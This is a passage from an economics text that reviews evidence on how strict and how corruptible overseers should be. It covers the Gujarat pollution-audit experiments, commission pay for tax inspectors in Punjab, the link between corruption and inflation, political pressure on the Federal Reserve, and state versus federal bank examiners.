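In the models of lobbying, the government should offset outside influence by appointing a stricter overseer, but in several of the models here it should ask less of the people the overseer inspects. The advice differs because the government can change different things in the two sets of models. A milder rule reduces F, the amount a violator will pay to escape punishment. A stricter overseer has a higher R, because they find letting a violation pass unpleasant as well as risky.

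Suppose the inspector in the first example minds overlooking pollution as much as losing 50. The lowest bribe the inspector will accept rises from 50 to 100, so bribery no longer saves the factory money, and it pays the full fine of 100 to the state. Cutting the fine to 50 would also have ended the bribery, but violators would have paid half as much. If the government can find such an inspector at no extra cost, appointing one is better than cutting the fine. It also lets the government impose harsher rules, because the largest fine it can collect equals the smallest bribe the inspector would accept.

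Models of inspection seldom consider choosing inspectors for their strictness because they describe large bureaucracies. A government can examine the record of each candidate for a central bank's committee, but it can't do the same for thousands of food or factory inspectors, so it writes the rules for the inspectors it is likely to get. Choosing an inspector who is only somewhat stricter also may not stop bribery. One who minds a violation as much as losing 20 still takes a bribe from the factory, but charges 85 instead of 75.

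A strict inspector's motive also matters. An inspector who wants clean rivers has no reason to report a factory that doesn't pollute. One who enjoys imposing fines would be just as hard to bribe, but would behave like an inspector motivated by a large reward, and innocent people would have reason to fear both.

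## Field experiments with auditors and inspectors

In the models of bribery, a government can change the rule, the fine, the inspector's pay or the inspector's risk of getting caught. Economists have tested some of these changes on working auditors and inspectors. In the best-known experiment, in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers kept the pollution limits the same and changed who hired, paid and checked the people who measured pollution.

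### Auditors who work for the polluter

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to commission an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court introduced the audits because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

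The court set some safeguards. Audit teams must have qualified staff and renew their certificate every two years, an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports and only skimmed them, and factory owners then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

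The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, which the researchers picked at random, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the one it got.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen but not where.
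4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The experiment therefore varied independence, pay and checking all at once. The legal limits and the penalties for breaking them stayed the same for every plant.

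Under the old arrangement, plants hired their own auditors. The limit for dust from factory boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. These auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. When the colleges measured the same plants, they found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Since about 44% of readings were actually over it, roughly two-thirds of violations went unreported.

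Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, which left roughly one violation in seven unreported. Some cheating continued. Auditors reported dust readings just under the limit at 39% of plants, while back-checks found such readings at 14%.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not hired it. The lenient reports therefore did not come from unusually lenient people. Rogoff's remedy is to appoint someone with different preferences, but here the same firms became stricter because plants lost most of their influence over them. In terms of the lobbying models, the reform raised the auditors' effective weight on accuracy without changing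 their preferences.

### Why honest reports cut only the worst pollution

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. Plants under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although other samples from those plants suggest that the high readings were genuine.

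The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points from 57%, which could easily be chance. Almost all the improvement came from plants far above the limit, probably because plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found the plant at less than one and a half times the limit. It did so in more than 70% of cases when they found the plant above ten times the limit.

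Honest auditing thus made plants obey the limit the regulator enforced in practice, which was much laxer than the legal one. To get more plants under the legal limit, Gujarat would also have had to punish small violations more often, which reliable reports make easier. In Immordino and Pagano's model, the best standard gets stricter as corruption falls, so audit reform and tighter enforcement may work well together.

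Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of cleaner air and water was about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost leaves out what plants spent on running their new equipment. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges doing the back-checks might start to collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the reform mattered

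The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but there is some evidence about the effect of pay. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect the fee, and there was no similar jump at the other plants. But the fee changed at the same time for all the treated plants, so something else that happened to them then could have caused the jump.

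The evidence on checking is weaker. Late in the second year, the researchers began back-checking some of the comparison plants without telling the auditors beforehand. Audit firms that had just had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at other comparison plants, presumably because they realised those plants might be checked too.

The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the money and still invent readings, or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Assigning auditors by lottery would help little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

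A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of the lottery. Mayors and councils chose the auditors of their own municipal accounts until a 2011 law replaced their choice with a random draw. Each municipality switched when its sitting auditor's term ended, so the economist Silvia Vannutelli could compare those that had switched with those still waiting. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022), Vannutelli found that municipalities with randomly drawn auditors ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The reform changed the auditors' independence but not the budget rules. But the draw may also have brought in different auditors, who could account for some of the improvement. A surplus is also an indirect sign of honest auditing, whereas the back-checks in Gujarat measured the auditors' errors directly.

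### More inspections

A government that doubts its inspectors may send them out more often. The same researchers tried this in Gujarat at the same time. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment. For half of the 960, the regulator roughly doubled the number of government inspections, and it had to allocate the extra visits at random. The experiment varied the amount of scrutiny, while the inspectors' employer, the limits and the penalties stayed the same. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which reports came from the extra inspections, and the records suggest that they treated those reports like any others.

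Doubling inspections did little to reduce pollution. *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports in the data appendix that the share of readings within the limit rose by 3.7 percentage points from 61%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The extra visits made no detectable difference to the share of readings below two, five or ten times the limit. They seem to have brought some plants that were slightly over the limit within it, without changing how much the heavy polluters emitted. A letter reminding plants of their obligations had no significant effect.

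The regulator's own choice of plants helps explain the weak result. When it chose for itself, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. Random visits mostly went to cleaner plants, so inspectors found fewer extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator assigns reduces pollution three times as much as a random one.

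That estimate comes from a model of how plants and the regulator behave, because no group of plants received extra inspections of the regulator's choosing. The evidence that the regulator chooses well which plants to inspect is more direct. The researchers measured pollution themselves, kept the results from the regulator, and counted its inspections over the following year. Plants polluting at more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than plants within it, after allowing for the regulator's own past readings. Inspectors evidently knew things about the plants that were not in the regulator's files.

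Duflo and colleagues describe the regulator's information on pollution as poor and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Their simulations indicate that a regulator with little information does best to concentrate its inspections on the plants that look worst, while one with better information can spread them out and reach moderately dirty plants that would be cheap to clean up.

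Discretion is risky when inspectors take bribes, because an inspector who chooses which plants to visit can be paid to leave some alone. The 2018 study can't measure this risk because its model combines disruption and any bribes into a single cost of inspection for the plant. Frequent visits to the dirtiest plants are also hard to interpret, since an inspector looking for bribes would go there too.

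Together, the two Gujarat experiments suggest that a government should check how useful its inspectors' reports are before it pays for more of them. Random visits improved the back-checks, where the aim was to keep auditors from predicting which readings would be verified, but they were a poor way to find polluters because they did not use what the regulator already knew.

### Tax inspectors on commission

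Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who earned more for being accurate, tax inspectors in the Pakistani province of Punjab earned more for collecting more revenue, which is closer to paying an overseer to be strict. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, worked with the provincial government on an experiment in all 482 of its urban property tax districts. In 218 of them, chosen at random, the local team of three officials received a share of whatever it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. The share averaged 30%, and many officials at least doubled their salaries.

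The experiment tested three pay schemes. The first rewarded revenue alone. The second added or subtracted up to three-quarters of an official's basic salary according to how accurately the team assessed properties and how satisfied taxpayers were, as measured by an independent survey. The third used a wider set of criteria and left some of the judgement to the tax department. Tax rates did not change, and the same officials stayed in charge.

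Property tax in Punjab gives inspectors and owners many opportunities for private deals. The tax on a rented house is ten times the tax on an owner-occupied one, and the tax on a commercial building is three to six times the tax on a residential one. An inspector can record a property in the lower-taxed category, and few others will check.

In the bargaining example from the models of bribery, a commission should raise some bribes and prevent others. Suppose a landlord can save 100 in tax if the inspector records the house as owner-occupied, and the inspector's expected punishment is 20. If they split the gain equally, the bribe is 60. With a 30% commission, the inspector also gives up 30 by hiding the tax, so the bribe rises to 75 and the government still gets nothing. Now suppose a shop owner could also save 100, but the shop is on a main road and so conspicuous that the inspector's expected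 punishment is 80. Without the commission, the bribe is 90. With it, the inspector would want at least 110, which is more than the tax, so the shop owner pays the tax.

In Punjab, after two years, tax revenue was about 10% higher in the districts with performance pay and had grown 46% faster than elsewhere. The gain came from a few properties that inspectors newly assessed or reassessed. Their owners paid much more tax but did not report the higher bribes that other owners reported. These properties were worth about 67% more than the typical one, and inspectors in the performance-pay districts targeted even more valuable ones. Owners with political connections, who usually escaped reassessment, also seem to have lost that protection.

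For most owners, the tax bill stayed the same but the bribe went up. They estimated that the usual bribe for a property like theirs was about 594 rupees ($6) higher than owners elsewhere estimated, an increase of about a third, and said that people paid bribes more often. Overseers whom the government pays to be strict therefore gain bargaining power, as Mookherjee and Png's theory of enforcers' pay predicts.

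Polinsky and Shavell feared that rewards would lead inspectors to threaten innocent people. There is little sign of that in Punjab. Khan and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 properties and recalculated the tax on each from its size, location and use. Owners of typical properties paid less than they owed, while owners of reassessed ones paid about the right amount. Average taxpayer satisfaction did not fall. Because the tax follows a formula, owners can tell when an inspector is demanding too much, which is harder when the charge is subjective.

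Rewarding accuracy and satisfaction as well as revenue had less effect than the Gujarat results might suggest. Revenue from the current year's tax rose by about 16% where pay depended on revenue alone, by 8% where it also depended on a survey of accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction, and by a statistically insignificant 4% under the flexible scheme. The survey bonus made taxpayers slightly more satisfied, but accuracy differed little between the schemes. One likely reason is that the bonus depended on a district's rank in the survey, while auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their own measurements within days.

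In Punjab, inspectors paid on commission focused on a few valuable buildings because those brought in the most money. Inspectors who cared about fair taxation might have focused on other buildings.

### Strictness and corruptibility together

None of these studies varied both how strict the overseer was and how easily it could be corrupted, and no other field experiment appears to have done so. The two overlapping experiments in Gujarat came closest. Among the plants that needed an audit, about a quarter had both reformed audits and extra inspections, a quarter had only the reformed audits, a quarter had only the extra inspections, and the rest had neither. The overlap varied how independent the auditors were and how often plants were inspected, but neither the inspectors nor the legal limits became stricter.

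According to the supplement by Duflo and colleagues, the extra inspections alone raised the share of readings within the limit by 3.7 percentage points, the audit reform alone by 2.9, and both together by 2.9. These estimates suggest that combining the reforms added nothing, but the margin of error for their interaction is about 7 points either way, so they could also have reinforced each other. The researchers would have needed about seven times as many plants to have a good chance of detecting an interaction as large as the effect of the inspections, which may be one reason such experiments are rare.

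The experiments therefore support making overseers independent, checking their work and paying them for accuracy. To decide how strict a corruptible overseer should be, a government has only the models, which disagree, and whatever it can learn from observational data.

An experiment like the one in Gujarat could test whether corruption calls for a milder rule or a stricter overseer. Researchers could let half the plants choose their auditors and give the rest reformed audits, then tighten the enforced limit for a random half of each group. If Immordino and Pagano are right, the tighter limit should achieve less where plants still choose their auditors, and might even lead some plants to give up complying. Researchers could test the case for a stricter overseer by assigning some plants auditors with a record of severe reports. There are probably enough of these auditors, since Duflo and colleagues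 cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under the old arrangement. If strictness makes up for outside influence, they should improve reporting most where the plant still pays the fee.

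## What data on central banks show

Economists can't assign central bankers to countries by lottery, as researchers in Gujarat did with auditors and factories, so they have to compare countries or follow one country over time. Much of this work starts from the observation that corrupt countries tend to have higher inflation.

### Corruption and inflation

According to Myles and Yousefi's *Corruption and Seigniorage* (2012), Al-Marhubi first documented the link between corruption and higher inflation in 2000, and most later studies have found it too. Myles and Yousefi compared 164 countries between 1995 and 2010. A country that scored ten points better on the Heritage Foundation's 100-point index of freedom from corruption had inflation about 5.5 percentage points lower, after allowing for economic growth, money growth and openness to trade.

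Al-Marhubi argued that corruption drains tax revenue and the government prints money to replace it, an argument Huang and Wei later turned into a model. The rival explanation is that central bankers are themselves corrupt and let the money supply grow faster because they profit from it. Lost tax revenue is a reason to have a less strict central banker, but if central bankers are corrupt, the priority is to fight corruption.

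Some cases fit neither explanation neatly. In 1979 the International Monetary Fund sent Erwin Blumenthal, a German central banker, to help run the central bank of Zaire. Schinke recounts that Blumenthal repeatedly had to pay out the bank's foreign reserves for President Mobutu's private purposes. Blumenthal took no bribes, and the money did not replace lost tax revenue.

In a dissertation, Schinke tried to find out which explanation is right. The World Economic Forum had asked 8,000 business people in 80 countries how common bribes were in their industry, including bribes for loans and bribes over taxes, on a scale from 1 (common) to 7 (never). Schinke used bribes for loans as a sign of corruption in and around the central bank, and bribes over taxes as a sign of lost revenue. Loan bribes can reach the central bank because officials who supervise banks can demand a share of what the banks'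 loan officers take. The table shows how average inflation between 1994 and 2003 differed in countries that scored one point better. For example, −47% means inflation of 5.3% instead of 10%.

| Also allowing for | Countries | Less bribery over loans | Less bribery over taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 79 | −47% | −37% |
| Income per head | 79 | −28% | −5% |
| Income per head and unregistered business | 79 | −10% | +28% |
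| Income per head and central bank independence | 47 | −16% | −6% |

Only the two figures in the first row are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and both are large. The first estimate implies that with France's score for loans, Nigeria's inflation would have averaged about 6.5% instead of 25%. Allowing for income per head raises the 6.5% to about 12%, because poor countries tend to have both more corruption and more inflation, for many reasons. In the last row, the result for loans is weaker mainly because 32 countries drop out. The link was still insignificant when Schinke kept the same smaller group but left out central bank independence.

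Myles and Yousefi's regression controls for income growth but not income level, so its result may partly reflect the same gap between rich and poor countries. They cite a study by Smith-Hillman that found a link across all countries together, but no significant link among African countries alone or industrialised countries alone.

### Lost taxes or corrupt bankers?

Schinke's two bribery scores, one for loans and one for taxes, have a correlation of 0.93. When both go into one regression, less bribery over loans goes with lower inflation, but less bribery over taxes goes with higher inflation. Schinke treats this as evidence against Huang and Wei, though it seems unlikely that less bribery over taxes causes inflation. The estimate depends on the few countries whose two scores differ much, such as Haiti and Greece, where bribery was far more common over taxes than over loans. When Schinke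 controls for a country's region, the difference between the scores no longer has a significant effect.

A smaller comparison of 23 countries, most of them formerly communist, uses a more direct measure, taken from a survey in which the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development asked business people how much the central bank's "mishandling of funds" affected them. Countries where business people reported a greater effect had higher inflation, and the link grew stronger when Schinke allowed for income and tax evasion. More tax evasion went with lower inflation, the opposite of what the lost-revenue explanation suggests.

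These results also have weaknesses. Mishandling can mean incompetence, and people who have lived through high inflation may think worse of their central bank regardless of what its officials did. Schinke tried to correct for this by removing the part of each country's score that its rating for central bank quality could predict. The link remained, but the correction works only if inflation affects both answers equally. The sample also has very few countries for a regression with four or five explanatory variables.

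Schinke concludes that the data confirm neither theory beyond doubt and that economists should reject the theory of the honest banker. The evidence supports only the first conclusion. A negative link between tax corruption and inflation does not refute the lost-revenue explanation, because inflation can fall as leakage gets worse in Huang and Wei's model, and Myles and Yousefi found something similar in a different model. Blackburn and co-authors found strong support for the lost-revenue explanation in a study of 82 countries over 20 years that took account of how governments balance their budgets.

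Inflation may also cause corruption. Schinke points out that inflation can raise the real tax burden, which gives people a reason to bribe tax officials, and can make banks reluctant to lend, which gives borrowers a reason to bribe bankers.

Data on money growth don't settle which explanation is right, since both involve printing too much money. *The corruption-inflation nexus* (2016) found that corruption was still linked to inflation after controlling for the money supply, which suggests that neither explanation is complete. A better test would examine how central banks respond to slumps, which ten-year averages of inflation hide. The corrupt conservative in Schinke and Lambsdorff's model tightens policy after an oil shock, which a banker who is only replacing lost taxes has no reason to do.

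### Lobbies and the choice of a target

Colla De Robertis's data on monetary committees contained no measure of lobbying. Wilson and Heckelman (2021) used a rough measure in *Targeting Inflation Targeting*. They counted the banking and labour groups listed in a directory of trade associations for 154 countries between 1985 and 2008, then divided the counts by income per head, assuming that a group has more influence in a poorer country. Countries with more banking groups were more likely to have an official inflation target, and countries with more labour groups were less likely to. This is what one would expect, since banks tend to dislike inflation and workers have more to fear from unemployment.

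The effects were not significant in the most democratic countries. They were mostly weaker where the law protected the central bank's governor from dismissal or gave the bank a clear objective. Both average effects were no longer significant when Wilson and Heckelman left out the countries that joined the euro. The number of groups is also a poor measure of influence, since one powerful association may achieve more than ten weak ones.

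If the pattern is real, it complicates models of lobbying, because outsiders seem to influence how strict the mandate is as well as the central banker's later decisions. A strict mandate in a country with powerful banks could protect against capture or result from it.

### Presidents and the Federal Reserve

Political pressure is easier to observe than bribery because some of it leaves a record. For *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) used archives to compile a list of personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. There were more than 800, according to Maryland Today. Richard Nixon had 160 in five years as president, and Bill Clinton had six in eight years.

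A president may meet the Fed chair for reasons other than applying pressure, such as to hear the chair's views during a recession. But historians know that before the 1972 election, Nixon pressed the Fed chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy. Drechsel used this episode to work out which increases in contact were attempts to influence policy, and then estimated how the economy changed afterwards, beyond what other conditions would explain.

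In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Drechsel wrote that when pressure adds ten contacts in a quarter, interest rates fall by about one percentage point within a few quarters, and prices then rise slowly and stay higher. Nixon had 17 contacts a quarter in late 1971. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2024) calculated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8%. Neither the 2024 version nor the newer one found a positive effect on economic activity, and the 2024 version found weak signs that activity falls.

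This is what Rogoff's model predicts for a more lenient banker. Drechsel also found that pressure raises expected inflation more than an ordinary loosening of policy does. That would make sense if people take an interest rate cut made under pressure as a sign that the Fed will give way again. In the models' terms, they have revised their estimate of its effective weight.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Drechsel allows for other influences such as government spending and events abroad, but most of the pressure in the data comes from the 1970s, when oil prices were also pushing up inflation. Counting personal contacts also understates the pressure from a president who prefers to attack the Fed in public.

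In *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2023), Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied that kind of pressure by looking at how markets reacted to messages on Twitter during Donald Trump's first term. Each message has an exact time, so economists can compare prices just before and just after it, when little else is likely to have changed. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the pressure had moved interest rates. This method measures what investors expect the Fed to do, and investors may be wrong.

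*Jawboning the Fed* (October 2026) extends this work to eight administrations, from the last years of Ronald Reagan's presidency to Trump's second term. It measures daily public pressure on the Fed from elected and appointed officials. The results suggest that pressure changes the interest rate path that investors expect, although calls for higher rates have no detectable effect. Pressure does not change market expectations of inflation.

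The paper interprets this as a sign that investors still trust the Fed to meet its inflation target. Drechsel finds that pressure raises expected inflation, but the two studies measure different things. Drechsel's result depends on a president's long private campaign, to which the Fed chair gave in, whereas one more public remark may tell investors little they did not already know. An earlier episode in *Political pressure and markets reaction* fits this explanation. When Trump repeatedly criticised the Fed chair, Jerome Powell, in May and June 2019, the first comment caused a small change in expected interest rates, and the next had little effect for weeks.

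*Jawboning the Fed* also describes how pressure could work on a central banker who never gives in. Central banks watch market expectations when they set interest rates. If investors think a president's attacks will succeed, those expectations shift, and the bank may respond to the shift without realising that the president caused it. A stricter banker might not prevent this, because it can happen without anyone changing the banker's mind.

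Central banks outside the United States also come under pressure. In March 2026, Rogoff urged the Japanese prime minister to respect the independence of the Bank of Japan. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, analysed written sources about central banks around the world and found that pressure was the exception. Such a count includes only pressure that somebody wrote about, so it misses overseers who give in before anyone presses them, as in Groll and O'Halloran's definition of capture.

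### Why a government may want too strict a banker

Drechsel's history suggests that politicians want lenient central bankers. But Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, argue that a government seeking re-election wants a central banker who is stricter than is good for society, and will pressure that banker anyway.

Their model is close to Rogoff's, except that the shock to the economy comes from the government's competence, g. Competence averages zero across possible governments and has a standard deviation of σ. An incompetent government might impose tariffs or badly designed regulations that raise both prices and unemployment. By the election, voters have worked out the incumbent's competence from the unemployment rate, but they know nothing about the challenger's. In the notation used for Rogoff's model, they keep the incumbent if

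(k − g)² ≤ k² + σ²/(1 + d)².

The left side measures how far output will fall short of the desired level, k, under the incumbent. The first term on the right is the same shortfall under an average challenger, and the second is the risk of choosing a challenger whose quality is unknown. A lower d makes the challenger riskier, because the bank does less to soften the effects of an unexpectedly bad government. The bank can't soften the effects of the incumbent's known faults, because the public expects them, but a strict bank limits the inflation they cause.

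The following figures assume k = 2 and σ = 1, with competence following a bell curve.

| Banker's weight on output (d) | Least competent government that voters keep (g) | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.06 | 52% |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 54% |
| 0 | −0.24 | 59% |

A government that cares only about re-election therefore wants a banker who cares only about prices, while the challenger would prefer one who cares only about unemployment. The best banker for society is between the two but stricter than Rogoff's, because voters keep some governments of below-average competence in office, which add to the inflation bias. Unlike in Rogoff's model, a strict banker also raises average unemployment by helping weak governments survive.

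The argument holds only if the banker's term extends beyond the election and the government appoints the banker before it knows how competent it will be. It also applies only to policies that raise prices and unemployment together. If a government's mistakes affected only total spending, the bank could offset them completely, and its strictness would not matter to voters.

Dziuda and Pflueger then let the government secretly push inflation above the bank's choice before the election. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, which would make the government look more competent. Voters foresee this and judge the government as though it had pushed as hard as it could. A government that held back would look less competent than it was, so every government pushes. The bank also foresees the push and aims for lower inflation to offset it. Inflation, unemployment and the election result therefore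 end up the same as they would without the pressure.

Reagan's dealings with the Fed chair Paul Volcker illustrate both halves of the argument. Reagan reappointed Volcker, a well-known opponent of inflation, in 1983. But Volcker later recalled a meeting where Reagan's aide James Baker said the president did not want interest rates to go up before the election. Volcker had not been planning to raise them. Nixon's pressure on Burns fits the argument less well. In the model, the bank offsets all the pressure, but Drechsel found that prices rose.

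### Strict mandates and re-election

To test the model, Dziuda and Pflueger looked at 91 national elections in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. They scored each central bank's legal mandate as it stood in the 1970s, giving the highest score to banks whose main or only goal was stable prices. A mandate one standard deviation stricter was associated with a 7.5-percentage-point increase in the leader's chance of re-election. The result was similar after controlling for economic growth, inflation and the government's budget balance.

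The model also implies that governments that appoint their own central bankers should choose stricter ones and so win re-election more often. Leaders did tend to do worse where someone else made the appointment, but this result was less reliable. An overall index of central bank independence had no significant relation to re-election, presumably because it combines a feature that helps governments with one that hurts them.

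The link with mandates is weaker than 91 elections might suggest. Each country's score stays the same throughout the period, so there are only 20 mandates to compare, and two of them are identical because Luxembourg shared Belgium's monetary policy. Dziuda and Pflueger group elections by year rather than by country when calculating their margins of error, which may make those margins too small. The mandate alone accounts for only about 2% of the variation in election results.

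The introduction of the euro in 1999 offers a better comparison. Every country that joined acquired the European Central Bank's strict mandate, which was a bigger change for some than for others. Dziuda and Pflueger studied 105 elections up to 2015 in the original members and in Denmark, whose currency is tied to the euro. The chance of re-election rose by about 10 percentage points more where the mandate became stricter by 0.3 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, than where it did not change. The estimate is of borderline statistical significance.

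Countries that joined the euro were also making other economic reforms, which could have affected elections. Dziuda and Pflueger therefore present the results as consistent with their model, not as proof that strict mandates keep governments in power. They think the most obvious kind of reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern. A government that expects to lose may create a strict central bank to restrain its successor, which would make strict mandates more common where governments often fall.

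### What the data cannot reveal about strictness

To find the best degree of strictness, an economist would need to know the central banker's preferences, how well the law protects the banker, and how much influence outsiders actually have. Researchers measure these separately, and they measure all three poorly.

Legal independence is the easiest to score, but it has several parts. Wilson and Heckelman examined four, including the rules for appointing the governor and the limits on lending to the government, and found correlations between them of only 0.26 to 0.58. A bank can therefore be independent in one respect and exposed in another. Dziuda and Pflueger use the legal mandate as a proxy for the banker's preferences, although two people can apply the same mandate very differently. Counts of meetings, tweets or lobby groups measure attempts at influence, so they don't show whether an attempt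 succeeded or whether an overseer gave in without one.

Researchers can infer at most the effective weight from inflation and output. In the lobbying example, an honest banker with a weight of 0.53 and a lobbied one with a weight of 0.16 set the same policy, so researchers could not tell them apart with any amount of this data.

A government can't learn how strict a central banker should be by copying other countries. If Dziuda and Pflueger are right, politicians choose strict central bankers partly to stay in office, and if Wilson and Heckelman are right, banks and unions also influence the choice. The most useful evidence would compare different central bankers in the same country under the same pressure. Drechsel can estimate how Nixon's pressure affected prices with Burns in charge of the Fed, but not how it would have affected them with someone stricter.

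## What data on bank supervisors, rating agencies and examiners show

In the United States, two overseers that differ in strictness examine the same state-chartered banks. One is the state's banking department, and the other is a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s they have mostly taken turns, under a law meant to spare banks from two examinations in one year. The schedule is fixed at 12 or 18 months, so neither overseer examines banks mainly when they are in trouble.

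### Two supervisors for the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave banks between 1996 and 2010. Both apply the same rules and end each examination with a score from 1, for a sound bank, to 5. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those to a score of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

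When federal examiners had their turn, banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit. Some banks began adjusting their books two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Federal examiners may also rate a bank lower because they expect a lenient colleague to follow them, which would make the measured gap larger.

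The gap between state and federal ratings alone doesn't show which side was right. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the states were too lenient, because the gap was larger in states where more banks failed and where banks repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis. A bank was also 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" if the gap in its past ratings was one standard deviation larger. But a weak local economy could produce both lenient supervisors and failing banks. And a problem bank is defined as one with a score of 4 or 5, which federal examiners give more readily. The state supervisors' association commented on an early version of the paper (CSBS 2012), and state supervisors complained that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks.

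Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors had examined many of these banks together. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks that had only federal supervisors. Rotation gave each bank a more lenient examiner half the time, although it can also end an overly close relationship, as with the auditors in Gujarat and Italy.

### Why the state supervisors were more lenient

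Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap between state and federal ratings: state supervisors may care more about the local economy, they may lack money and skill, or the banks may have captured them. The table shows how much wider the gap was when each factor differed by one standard deviation.

| Factor | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment in the state | about 50% |
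| Larger bank | about 30% |
| Fewer state examiners moving on to jobs in finance | about 25% |
| Slower growth in house prices | about 20% |
| Less spending on training examiners | about 10% |

The first and fourth rows support the local-economy explanation, and the third and fifth support the resources explanation. The most lenient states were those whose examiners seldom moved into finance, the opposite of what we would expect if banks had rewarded leniency with jobs. Neither convictions of state officials for corruption nor a ranking of states' integrity laws was related to the gap. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that nothing supports the capture explanation.

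The result for larger banks makes that conclusion a little too strong. State banking departments are funded by fees that rise with a bank's size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. A large bank can also threaten to switch to a national charter, which would deprive the state department of its fees. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so the result fits all three explanations. The data are evidence against supervisors trading leniency for jobs, but they don't show whether the departments depended on the banks that funded them.

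A supervisor who cares more about local jobs resembles a central banker who puts more weight on output, so appointing someone stricter is a suitable remedy. Stricter written rules would probably do less, since the two sides already shared the rules and differed most where the rules left most to judgement. A stricter appointee would correct the average gap but not the way it varies with unemployment. If the average gap is 1, it is about 1.5 when unemployment is one standard deviation above normal and 0.5 when it is one below. A fixed correction of 1 would leave supervision too lenient by 0.5 in the slump and too strict by 0.5 in the boom. Where the leniency comes from poor training or from fees, the state would do better to change the budget.

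Federal examiners also soften their ratings. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) studied the Federal Reserve's ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. It compared each rating with one predicted from the bank's past ratings, accounts and market data. Examiners were on average 0.28 grades too lenient during the financial crisis and 0.08 grades too harsh in 2014, and they became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023.

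Differences in strictness between individual examiners also partly persisted from bank to bank. An examiner who had graded other banks one grade more harshly than predicted graded the next bank about a quarter of a grade more harshly than predicted. A large agency could therefore choose overseers for their strictness, at least if it keeps such records, although models of inspection usually assume that it can't.

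When a rating was one grade harsher than predicted, the bank's assets shrank by 5.9%, its lending fell and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Unexpectedly lenient ratings led to slightly more bad loans later. Agarwal and colleagues had found no effect of federal examiners on loan growth, but they compared short turns at mostly small banks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) also found a trade-off. According to the summary in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), stricter supervision closes failing banks sooner and saves the FDIC money, but it tightens credit.

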